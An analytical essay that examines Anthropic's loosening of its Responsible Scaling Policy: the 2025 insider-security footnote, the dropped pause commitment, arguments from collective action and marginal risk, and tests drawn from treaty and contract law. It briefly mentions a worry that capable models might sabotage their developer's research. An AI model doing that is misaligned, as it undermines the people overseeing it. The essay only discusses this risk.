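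It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also neglected to prepare. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of staff to work on security, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the actual figure as 5.2 per cent. The company described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards keeping model weights on isolated networks, which would also help protect them against states. But it launched its research projects on "unprecedented" levels of security only around the time it dropped the requirement, reporting in April 2026 that they had begun. More effort from 2023 might have made Level 4 achievable, or might have made little difference. Since Anthropic is the one claiming to be unable to meet the requirement, and has most of the evidence, it is reasonable to expect the company to show what it tried and why that was not enough.

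### The insider footnote of May 2025

Nine months before version 3.0, Anthropic had already loosened a security requirement that was about to apply. The ASL-3 security standard lists the people who must not be able to steal the model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. In a footnote to version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, effective 14 May, it excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" and promised protection only against "basic insider risk".

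Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. On a plain reading, version 2.1 covered a disgruntled researcher who had such access and was working for nobody else, while version 2.2 does not.

On 22 May, eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic presented this as a proactive step that its policy allowed. It had not determined that the model needed the standard, but said it could not rule this out. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, so the policy required the ASL-3 safeguards.

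In the change log, Anthropic defended the new footnote by arguing that the extra protection was unnecessary. The biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a widely shared jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. Few employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view they add little to the risk. With models that can do AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the models themselves. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and published the old and new wording side by side. It also had controls on the people it had just excluded. According to its activation report, an employee needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and the access expired automatically.

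Critics thought that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. They pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its own staff may also be vulnerable to hackers. Critics also doubted Anthropic's reasoning about AI research, since a less careful developer could steal such a model and use it to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security would have to suffice for every model up to the much higher ASL-4 threshold.

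Some critics suspected that Anthropic had breached its commitment. If Anthropic had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and the company's security met only the new wording, it would have been out of compliance until the text changed. The critics acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. They also accepted that the immediate danger was small and that other developers' security commitments were mostly weaker. In the change log, Anthropic did not address whether it had met the old wording.

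Karnofsky later gave a different reason for the narrower standard, which was that the wider one was unrealistic in the time available. The two reasons could both be true, but they have different consequences. If the protection was unnecessary, dropping it was a recalibration, and Anthropic did not need to show that it was infeasible. The argument from the biological threat is plausible, though the one from AI research is weaker. If the protection was needed but not ready, the policy required Anthropic to find interim measures that were just as good or hold the model back. Anthropic chose the release date, and because its public explanation covered only whether the protection was necessary, it gave readers no reason to ask whether the date should have been later.

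## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment by pausing, so its defence has to be that a pause by one company would do no good, or would do harm. The reasoning appears at the start of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4:

1. The danger to society depends on the models of all frontier developers taken together.
2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards, others will go on training and releasing models without them.
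3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.
4. The world may end up less safe than if the careful developer had carried on, so that developer should not promise to pause alone.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which a group would do better if all its members held back but no member gains by holding back alone. The first premise is easy to accept. The next two are predictions about competitors, and Anthropic writes that the situation they describe "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. In an exchange reprinted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic admits that the company misjudged how the prospects for policy and coordination would look by 2026.

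### Small additions to a large risk

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger claim, arguing from marginal risk. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he saw no sense in Anthropic stopping while others go ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of several developers independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year.

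| Number of developers | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe | Percentage points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Each of the fifty developers can truthfully claim to add 2 percentage points or less to the risk of catastrophe, even when the total risk is above 60 per cent. The claim also becomes easier to make as the total rises, because a catastrophe is then more likely to happen even without the last developer. If every developer may proceed whenever its own addition is small, all fifty will proceed.

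Kaplan's claim to add no risk fits some dangers better than others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so if one is already available, a second adds very little risk. Similarly, a state that can steal an equally capable model from a competitor gains little by stealing Anthropic's. This supports Anthropic's decision on security, at least while it has no clear lead. But a model that sabotages its own developer's work adds to the danger from similar models elsewhere. The table is a better guide to dangers of that kind, and its total falls by almost 2 points if one of the five developers stops.

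In 2023, Anthropic rejected this sort of comparison. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it measured the danger of its models against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, and it wrote that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. Version 3.4 allows the comparison with conditions. If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how much the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, however small their share.

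Anthropic's other claim, that a pause could make the world less safe, depends on how competitors would react. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and four others have a 2 per cent chance each, for a total risk of 8.7 per cent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.8 per cent. If the others become more reckless without it and their risk rises to 2.5 per cent each, the total is 9.6 per cent. The pause does harm if it raises each of the others' risk by more than about an eighth.

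Anthropic doesn't estimate this effect in the policy, and informed people disagree even about its direction. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective action problem. Karnofsky thinks a pause would look like a false alarm and would probably help competitors recruit staff and raise money.

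### What the escape clauses required

Several frameworks had an escape clause that developers could use to deal with reckless competitors. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea of such policies, suggested a clause for cases where cautious developers slow down and incautious ones do not. Anthropic included a narrower clause in the main text of its first RSP, published the same month. According to Williams and Freund, it broadened the clause in the second version and moved it to a footnote. OpenAI announced one in April 2025.

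| Clause | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model, 2023 | Other developers' continued scaling poses an unacceptably high risk | First exhaust other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation; tell employees, the board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe; keep working for limits on all developers |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help in defence | Consult government authorities; present the case publicly as far as possible |
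| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm that the risk has changed; acknowledge the adjustment publicly; judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk; keep safeguards "at a level more protective" |

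METR's clause is the most demanding. A company that used it would have to try everything else first and then tell its own staff and governments that its models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Few companies would do that merely to escape an inconvenient safeguard, so the clause is much harder to use for a bad reason than for a good one. Its weakness is that it depends on the company knowing when the danger has become severe. Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing, now thinks it was based on an overestimate of what tests would reveal, and he would tone down the language about immediate danger.

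Ordinary commercial competition would hardly have counted as an emergency under Anthropic's 2023 clause, but it could under the 2024 clause. Anthropic also no longer had to consult anyone before lowering its safeguards. It had to lobby for regulation only once it decided to lower them, whereas METR wanted intensive advocacy to come first.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released something, and it is the only one in the table that sets a minimum for safeguards. OpenAI would keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the competitor's. However, its test of whether an adjustment meaningfully raises the overall risk is another form of marginal-risk reasoning, so it gets easier to pass as competitors become less safe. OpenAI also judges for itself whether all four conditions are met.

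Google DeepMind tied its commitments to competitors' behavior more broadly. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later.

### From an exception to the normal case

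Anthropic had always reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if others did not follow, as defenders of version 3.0 can point out. But Williams and Freund observed that version 3.0 reversed the default. This change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing.

Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If the evidence was unclear, the safeguards stayed. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development because of its lead only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes its lead is significant. Its promise to keep up with careful competitors also applies only if it is confident that they are following the industry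 recommendations. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. If the evidence is unclear, it has not promised to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

The first test of the lead condition may already be under way. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable once it passes the AI-research threshold, which the company reportedly declared met in November 2026. If so, what remains is whether a competitor will soon have such a model. With OpenAI releasing models like Astra, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that no competitor will.

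Mowshowitz objects to how Anthropic presented the old commitment. "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that", he writes. He accepts that Anthropic had said it might loosen the commitment in response to competitors, but only in an emergency. He argues that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a threshold, even if the risk it adds is not small. He overlooks Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead, but he is right about cases where its lead is narrower or it cannot prove that it leads.

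Anthropic's early statements support his objection. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's interest in such policies, described the RSP as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable part. In the first RSP, Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could support a pause. A company that meant to hold back only if its competitors did would have had little reason to write either of these things. The 2024 footnote did make the commitments conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund observe, but it came a year after Anthropic had given the impression that they were unconditional.

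Anthropic also had a practical reason to state the condition openly. A competitor gains nothing by matching an unconditional promise to pause, since Anthropic will stop anyway, but if Anthropic promises to pause only if certain competitors do too, they can secure its pause by agreeing to their own. Mowshowitz similarly says that a clear condition would have given others more reason to follow. So the collective action argument is a good reason to replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one, but it counts against leaving the condition vague.

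Williams and Freund compared three options and preferred dropping the pause commitment openly. They rejected the escape clause because it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. But Anthropic can still rely on that argument in a Risk Report under version 3.0. The temptation is probably weaker, because Anthropic no longer has a promised pause to avoid, and because a report that relies heavily on the argument needs extra approval.

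Their comparison also leaves out a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment but made it conditional on named competitors accepting the same terms, with an outside body to judge whether they had. Karnofsky is wary of such commitments because Anthropic can rarely be sure how good its competitors' safeguards are or what their unreleased models can do. He fears that it could have to take a very burdensome step that nobody thinks wise. This difficulty is real, but better information about competitors would reduce it.

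### Whether competitors would accept a deal

A conditional promise can work only if competitors would stop on some terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, two developers would both prefer a joint pause to a race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. An agreement can get both to pause if each can check that the other is keeping it, because each would give up racing in exchange for the other's pause.

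Karnofsky strongly denies that AI developers are in this position. He thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier, which he does not name, would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. That alone does not settle the matter, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma also gains if only the other stops. The answer depends on whether those companies would prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. Karnofsky seems to think they would not, and if he is right, no offer from Anthropic would persuade them to pause.

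If Anthropic needs a government to stop its competitors, then it matters how hard the company has pressed for that. Williams and Freund think that by its own logic Anthropic should be campaigning for stronger regulation and that its efforts have lagged behind, though they recognise that the political climate is difficult. McInnis is harsher in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, arguing that political will depends partly on what frontier developers tell the public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opened many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. A company that helped make a pause look unrealistic has a weaker claim to be excused on those grounds. METR's clause would have required Anthropic to show that it had exhausted such efforts before it went ahead, but the company could adopt version 3.0 without showing this.

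### Offers to slow down in 2026

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 in February 2026, expecting that others would not hold back. Between July and September, staff and heads of rival companies endorsed pacing AI development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, posted "Dario is right".

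These statements weaken the collective action defence but do not refute it. Karnofsky had acknowledged that the situation could change, and had written that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative. Such a pause looked more possible in September than in February. OpenAI had also just slowed some of its own training without waiting for competitors, which is better evidence than an endorsement.

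On the other hand, agreeing that the frontier should be paced doesn't commit anyone to stopping at a particular point. Altman pledged to give evaluators access, which a company can do while training as fast as before. The defence also needs only one capable company that would refuse to slow down. Three days after Amodei's essay, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

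The change of mood can be read in two ways. Anthropic may have been too pessimistic in February about what its competitors would accept, in which case it gave up the pause commitment too early. Or its competitors may have changed their minds later because of events such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which case Anthropic's forecast may have been reasonable at the time. Contract lawyers have long worked on the question of whether a change that a company should have foreseen can excuse it from a commitment.

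On either reading, if Anthropic dropped a commitment because nobody would join, that reason no longer applies once others offer to, and Anthropic needs a different one to leave the commitment out of its policy. It may have one, because Karnofsky also doubts that anyone can specify in advance when a pause would be wise, and competitors' willingness to join does not remove that doubt. But a company that relied mainly on the collective action argument in public should say that its reason has changed.

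Which commitments Anthropic should restore also depends on what its competitors offer. A competitor's pledge to admit evaluators is a reason for Anthropic to admit them too, as it had already promised to do. The pledge is not yet a reason to restore the old pause commitment, because no competitor has offered one in exchange, but it is a good reason to write a conditional commitment. Evaluators inside several companies could tell each company whether the others had met the agreed conditions, which is the information Karnofsky said Anthropic lacked. Anthropic could publish the capability at which it would stop, the competitors that would have to stop with it, and the evidence it would accept that they had. It need not wait for every developer to agree. In the example of five developers, the total risk falls from 9.6 to 4 per cent if three stop and the other two do not become more reckless.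 By mid-November, Anthropic had apparently not put any such terms into its policy.

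## Changed circumstances in contract and treaty law

Courts have long had to decide when changed circumstances release a party from a binding commitment. If they never allowed release, an unexpected event could ruin a party that acted in good faith, but if they allowed it whenever a commitment became unpleasant, the other side would gain nothing by securing one. Contract and treaty law both allow release on narrow conditions, most of which can also be posed as questions to a company that has loosened its safety framework.

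### Fundamental change in treaties

The standard rule for treaties is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and whose text the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), publishes. Under Article 62, a state may leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if:

1. the change is fundamental, compared with the circumstances when the parties made the treaty;
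2. the parties did not foresee it;
3. the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
4. the change radically transforms what the parties still have to do; and
5. the change does not result from that state's own breach of the treaty, or of another international obligation to one of the parties.

Under Article 65, a state that meets all five conditions must still tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and normally wait at least three months before leaving the treaty. If another party objects, the parties must seek a settlement. Argentina went further and declared that it did not accept changed circumstances as a ground for leaving a treaty at all.

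The leading cases show how strictly judges read the conditions. In 1961, Britain recognised Iceland's exclusive right to fish within 12 miles of its coast and agreed to withdraw its own boats from that zone over three years. In return, Iceland agreed that if Britain disputed any wider claim, either country could take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Ten years later, Iceland claimed a wider zone. Britain went to court, and Iceland refused to appear. It wrote that increasingly heavy fishing around its shores had changed the circumstances and that the 1961 agreement no longer applied.

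The International Court of Justice (1973) ruled by 14 votes to 1 that it could hear the case over Iceland's fishing claims. It accepted that a fundamental change can sometimes end a treaty, but the change must turn performance into "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The court did not decide whether fishing had changed fundamentally. Even if it had, more powerful trawlers had not made it any harder for Iceland to keep its promise, which was to let judges settle disputes over new claims.

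Iceland also seemed to argue that it had accepted the clause only to get its 12-mile limit recognised. Since most countries now accepted such limits, the argument went, it had made a concession for something it would have had anyway. The International Court of Justice answered that a party is not released from an agreement just because its motives for making it have faded. Iceland had already received what Britain promised, and the judges thought it "particularly inadmissible" to let a party abandon its own obligations after that. A developer whose framework has already reassured recruits and policymakers is in a similar position when that framework requires it to pause.

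The International Court of Justice's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) judgment is closer to the dispute about the RSP, because the party that wanted to leave was worried about doing harm. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and jointly run a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared environmental damage. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory, and in May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would end the treaty six days later. It argued that communism had collapsed in both countries, that the project had become less profitable, and that scientists and lawyers now took environmental damage more seriously.

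The Court rejected each of these reasons. The political situation had mattered in 1977, but the treaty's purpose was to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation, and those aims did not depend on socialism. Profits might be lower than expected, but not by enough to change the nature of the obligations. New environmental knowledge was not "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles that let the two countries adjust their plans to it. The Court reached the same conclusion about all the changes taken together.

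Hungary also claimed that performance had become impossible. Article 61 of the Convention allows this plea only if something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, as when a river dries up. The Court pointed out that the states drafting the Convention had considered extending the article to serious financial difficulties and decided against it. It added that if the two countries could no longer run the project jointly, this was originally because Hungary had not built its share.

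Finally, Hungary cited Czechoslovakia's substitute dam as grounds for ending the treaty. The Court agreed that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty by diverting the Danube, but the diversion came only in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice, so Hungary had acted before the breach it relied on. The treaty also did not lapse just because both sides had by then broken it. The judges thought that letting mutual breaches end a treaty would set a disturbing precedent.

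### Impracticability and hardship in contracts

American contract law is a little more forgiving. The usual starting point is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 261 excuses a party when an event makes its performance impracticable, if the party was not at fault and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not occur. The excuse fails if the contract or the circumstances indicate otherwise. Performance need not be impossible, but an ordinary rise in costs is not enough, because people agree to fixed prices partly to settle who will bear such a rise.

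*Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966) is the standard example. In October 1956, the American government hired a ship to carry wheat from Texas to Iran. The contract named no route, though ships normally went through the Suez Canal. A few days after the ship sailed, Egypt blocked the canal during the Suez crisis, so the ship went around Africa. The government paid the agreed price of about $306,000, and the shipping company sued for another $44,000.

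Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, asked whether something unexpected had happened, whether agreement or custom had assigned the risk to one party, and whether the event had made the voyage commercially impracticable. The company lost on the last point because the ship and crew could manage the longer voyage, the wheat would not spoil, and an extra cost of about 14 per cent was not enough.

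On the second question, Wright is more favourable to a party that wants to be excused. Egypt had nationalised the canal in July, so anyone chartering a ship in October knew there might be trouble. He wrote that foreseeing a risk does not prove that a party agreed to bear it. People leave foreseeable problems out of contracts because they cannot agree about them or are too busy. Under Article 62, by contrast, foresight alone defeats the plea.

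Other systems make the parties talk before anyone is released. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules drawn up by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, cover cases where events fundamentally upset the balance of a contract. Article 6.2.2 calls this hardship, but only if:

- the events happened, or the disadvantaged party learned of them, after it made the contract;
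- it could not reasonably have taken them into account;
- they were beyond its control; and
- it had not assumed the risk of them.

Under Article 6.2.3, a party suffering hardship may ask to renegotiate, but it must ask promptly and give reasons, and the request alone does not entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, either side may go to court, and the court may adapt the contract or end it.

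French civil courts long refused to adjust contracts when circumstances changed. In 1876, the highest of them would not let judges raise an irrigation fee set in the 1560s. Article 1195 of the Civil Code, in force since 2016, now lets a party ask for renegotiation when an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous, unless it had accepted that risk. The party must keep performing during the talks, and a judge can revise or end the contract if the talks fail. Under both sets of rules, a company with a good reason to change its obligations can seek a negotiation first and may get relief later.

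### Undertakings that one side may change

These rules all concern agreements that neither side could change alone. Anthropic could amend the RSP by itself, so the law on unilateral powers to change terms is in some ways a better comparison.

An illusory promise leaves its author free to perform or not, and courts do not treat it as a promise at all. Modest limits on the author's freedom can be enough to make it binding. Several American employers have required staff to take disputes to arbitration under programmes that the employer could change. In *Dumais v. American Golf* (2002), a federal appeals court found one such agreement illusory because the employer could alter it whenever it liked. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas upheld another because Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme and could not apply changes to disputes it already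 knew about. By this standard the RSP is a borderline case, because Anthropic could change any part of it but had to follow the published procedure and publish the result.

When both sides agree to a change, judges look at why one of them asked for it. Section 89 of the *Restatement* makes a modification binding if it is fair and equitable in view of circumstances the parties did not anticipate. In *Angel v. Murray* (1974), a refuse collector had a five-year contract with the city of Newport, Rhode Island, which usually gained 20 to 25 homes a year. When it gained 400, the city council agreed to pay him $10,000 a year more, and the state's supreme court upheld the increase. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen hired in San Francisco sailed to a remote Alaskan cannery, stopped work and demanded about double their pay. The manager agreed because he could not replace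 them, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the raise. The collector and the fishermen all wanted more pay for a job they had already accepted, but he had more homes to serve, while they mainly had a better bargaining position.

In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California considered a policy that an employer had adopted unilaterally. In 1986, Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, as long as no change materially affected the achievement of its business plan. In January 1990, it warned them that market conditions might force it to drop the policy. In October 1991, it announced that the policy would end the following April, to make the company more flexible and competitive. Managers who stayed got better pensions under a new plan. Sixty former managers sued, arguing that the company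 could not end the policy because no change of the kind the policy described had occurred.

The federal appeals court asked the California judges whether an employer may end such a policy even though its condition has not been met. They ruled four to three that it may, provided the policy has no definite duration and the employer waits a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits employees have already earned. Justice Chin, writing for the majority, thought the condition too vague to fix how long the policy would last. The managers argued that letting the company end the policy would make its promise illusory, but he replied that Pacific Bell had to honour the promise while it remained in force, and that managers who stayed on after the change had accepted the new terms.

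Chief Justice George dissented, joined by two colleagues. In his view, Pacific Bell had set a condition for ending the policy, and that condition had not been met. Ordinary contract law does not let one party drop a term just by giving the other side notice, and he saw no reason to treat an employer's promise differently. The company had also benefited from managers who stayed because of the promise.

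The majority's rule protects people from sudden and retrospective changes but gives them little assurance about the future. A manager who wanted to know whether she would keep her job in a downturn was assured only of some months' notice if she would not. The dissent's rule would have given her more security, but would also have led employers to write vaguer policies or none.

A similar problem arises in international law when a state makes an undertaking. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice considered France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court held that the statements were binding because France had made them publicly and meant to be bound, even though nobody had given France anything in return or formally accepted the undertaking. It refused to read into the statements "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".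 In 2006, the UN's International Law Commission set out principles for such declarations, under which a state may not revoke one arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration contains about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

### No counterparty, no consideration and no court

A safety framework lacks most of what these doctrines assume. Britain could object when Iceland tried to leave their agreement, and could also have released Iceland from it. The public has no representative who could object to a change in Anthropic's RSP or release the company from it. Contract law normally enforces a promise only if the promisor received something in return (consideration), and Anthropic did not ask the RSP's readers for anything. Anthropic's staff are the closest thing to a counterparty, since *Asmus*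 treats an employer's policy as part of the employment contract. But Pacific Bell's policy protected the managers' own jobs, whereas the RSP protects the public.

No judge has ruled on whether Anthropic's reasons were good enough. Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that changed circumstances never give a state an unchallengeable right to end a treaty. At most, the state may call for termination and, if the other side disagrees, take the dispute to an independent body. The Court did not need to decide this, because the 1961 agreement already gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes. If Britain was right, the doctrine requires an outside judge, and a developer that assesses its own excuse is not really applying it.

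A court cannot guarantee compliance. Iceland ignored the judgment and kept extending its waters, and in 1976 Britain accepted a 200-mile zone. Still, other governments knew from the judgment that Iceland's legal excuse had failed and could read the reasons why, whereas nothing comparable exists for the RSP.

Some of these differences are reasons to treat a developer more strictly than a party to a contract, and others are reasons to be more lenient. A shipping company and its customer can each insure against a closed canal, and the courts can leave the loss where the contract puts it. People who might die in an epidemic had no part in drafting the RSP and cannot insure themselves against the risk, so there is a case for holding Anthropic to a stricter standard. On the other hand, a company with no excuse for breaking a contract can usually pay damages and get out. Anthropic has nobody to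 pay, so if it had no excuse for dropping its pause commitment, it could satisfy the critics only by pausing, which is a harsher result than most contract disputes produce.

The legal tests are a good way to examine Anthropic's reasons for adopting version 3.0, because judges developed them for parties who had a strong motive to exaggerate how much circumstances had changed. However, the tests cannot determine whether Anthropic was entitled to adopt it.

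### Anthropic's reasons, element by element

In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic attributes the problem with the old policy to a combination of ambiguous tests, an anti-regulatory political climate, and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that competitors might continue if it stopped. The table applies the main legal elements to these four reasons.

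| Reason | Unforeseen in 2023? | A basis of the undertaking? | Changed the duty in kind? | Partly Anthropic's doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors would not stop | No | No, as published | No | Yes |
| Governments did not regulate | Partly | A motive, not a stated term | No | Disputed |
| Security against states was out of reach | No | No | Perhaps, if a pause would last years | Yes, in its timing |
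| Tests could not settle the danger | Largely, by Anthropic's account | Yes | To some extent | No |

Of the four changes, competition is the hardest to call unforeseen. Anthropic's escape clauses show that it had thought about rivals from the start, so in Judge Wright's terms, the policy had already allocated that risk. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Hungary was in the same position in May 1992, when it acted on a wrong that the other side had not yet committed.

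Anthropic has an answer to this last point. Hungary had to keep performing the treaty until its neighbour breached it, while Anthropic wanted to warn people before the old policy misled anyone further. An early warning is better than a late one, but a company can still announce in February that it expects to drop a commitment if its rivals go ahead, and then drop it when they do.

Whether Anthropic's own part in causing the competition counts against it depends on the standard. Article 62 excludes only changes that result from the party's own breach, and training more capable models did not breach the RSP. The UNIDROIT rule is stricter because it requires the events to be beyond the party's control. Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace, so it can hardly claim that the pace is beyond its control.

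Anthropic had hoped for governments' help at the higher thresholds, but regulation has been weak and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic planned to use its thresholds to persuade governments to act, so its defenders could say that this political background was much more closely tied to the purpose of the RSP than socialism was to the purpose of a dam.

Iceland's case shows the difference between what a party hoped for and what its commitment depended on. Some supporters of the RSP said in public that it was a step towards regulation, but Anthropic did not make its pause commitment conditional on governments taking that step. A voluntary promise to stop also matters most when the law does not require anyone to stop. Karnofsky, who led the revision, did not regard the lack of regulation as a recent discovery and said it did not prompt the change.

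How far regulation failed is also debatable, since Anthropic itself credits frameworks like the RSP with helping to shape early laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some critics think Anthropic's reliance on voluntary measures made governments less willing to go further, but nobody has shown this.

Anthropic's own statements weaken its case most on security, because it has admitted expecting from the start that it might not manage some later safeguards alone. That admission rules out relief under Article 62 and the UNIDROIT and French rules. Arguably, circumstances didn't change, since securing model weights against a state was no easier in 2023 than in 2026. Section 266 of the *Restatement* separately covers obstacles that already existed when the parties signed, but it excuses only a party that had no reason to know of them.

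Under Judge Wright's more lenient approach, a party can foresee a risk without accepting it. This could help Anthropic if it had known the security would be hard but left open what would follow. However, the RSP committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready, which allocated the risk very clearly.

Anthropic might have a stronger argument that the pause itself had changed in kind. A reader in 2023 could have imagined a pause of some months while engineers finished the safeguards, but Karnofsky came to expect one that might last years. That is a much greater change than a 14 per cent rise in the cost of a voyage, and perhaps makes the pause "essentially different" from what Anthropic undertook. But the policy set no limit on how long a pause could last, and Anthropic's early promise to keep its finances ready for one shows that it knew the burden could be heavy.

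The ambiguous tests come closest to meeting the legal conditions. Anthropic says it found the capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". An if-then commitment makes sense only if somebody can tell when its condition has been met, so this was a basic assumption of the policy, which its readers shared. Anthropic did not cause the difficulty. Because its policy treated doubtful models as dangerous, less conclusive tests might force it to stop more often for harmless models.

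The assumption was less secure in 2023 than this suggests. Anthropic had a rule for doubtful models, which would be needed only if tests could be inconclusive, so it had provided for some ambiguity, though probably not this much. The problem lies in the thresholds, so a court applying the hardship rules would be more likely to adapt them, by changing what counts as crossing one or who decides, than to delete what Anthropic had promised to do once a threshold was crossed.

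Anthropic could fairly object that it never relied on one reason alone, and that its reasons compound one another. Ambiguous results persuade fewer governments, and without governments one company faces the security problem by itself. Hungary made the same kind of argument and lost, but its reasons were less connected. Together, Anthropic's reasons make a good case for reopening the policy, but not a good case that something nobody could have provided for had made it obsolete, because Anthropic had foreseen most of the combination and written an escape clause and a review procedure for it. The International Court of Justice counted similar provisions against Hungary, reasoning that a party with a way to adapt an agreement has less need to leave it.

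Under *Asmus*, the most permissive of these rules, the reasons for a change hardly matter, and Anthropic has a stronger case. The pause commitment had lasted about 29 months, shorter than Pacific Bell's six years but not obviously unreasonable in a field that moves this fast. Unlike Pacific Bell's policy, the RSP also said that Anthropic could amend it, so the dissenting judges would have had less to object to. That provision would also help Anthropic under the principles for unilateral declarations.

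Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does worse on notice. Pacific Bell's managers had a general warning more than two years ahead and a firm date almost six months ahead. Some of Anthropic's staff saw drafts of version 3.0 for at least three months, but the public got the announcement and the new policy on the same day. The change was not urgent, because by Anthropic's account its models had not reached the higher thresholds. Publishing the draft in November 2025 would have given outsiders three months to object, the ordinary minimum under Article 65. The protection for benefits already earned is harder to apply, because it depends on what people did in reliance on the old commitment and what that entitles them to.

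### Suspending an obligation or ending it

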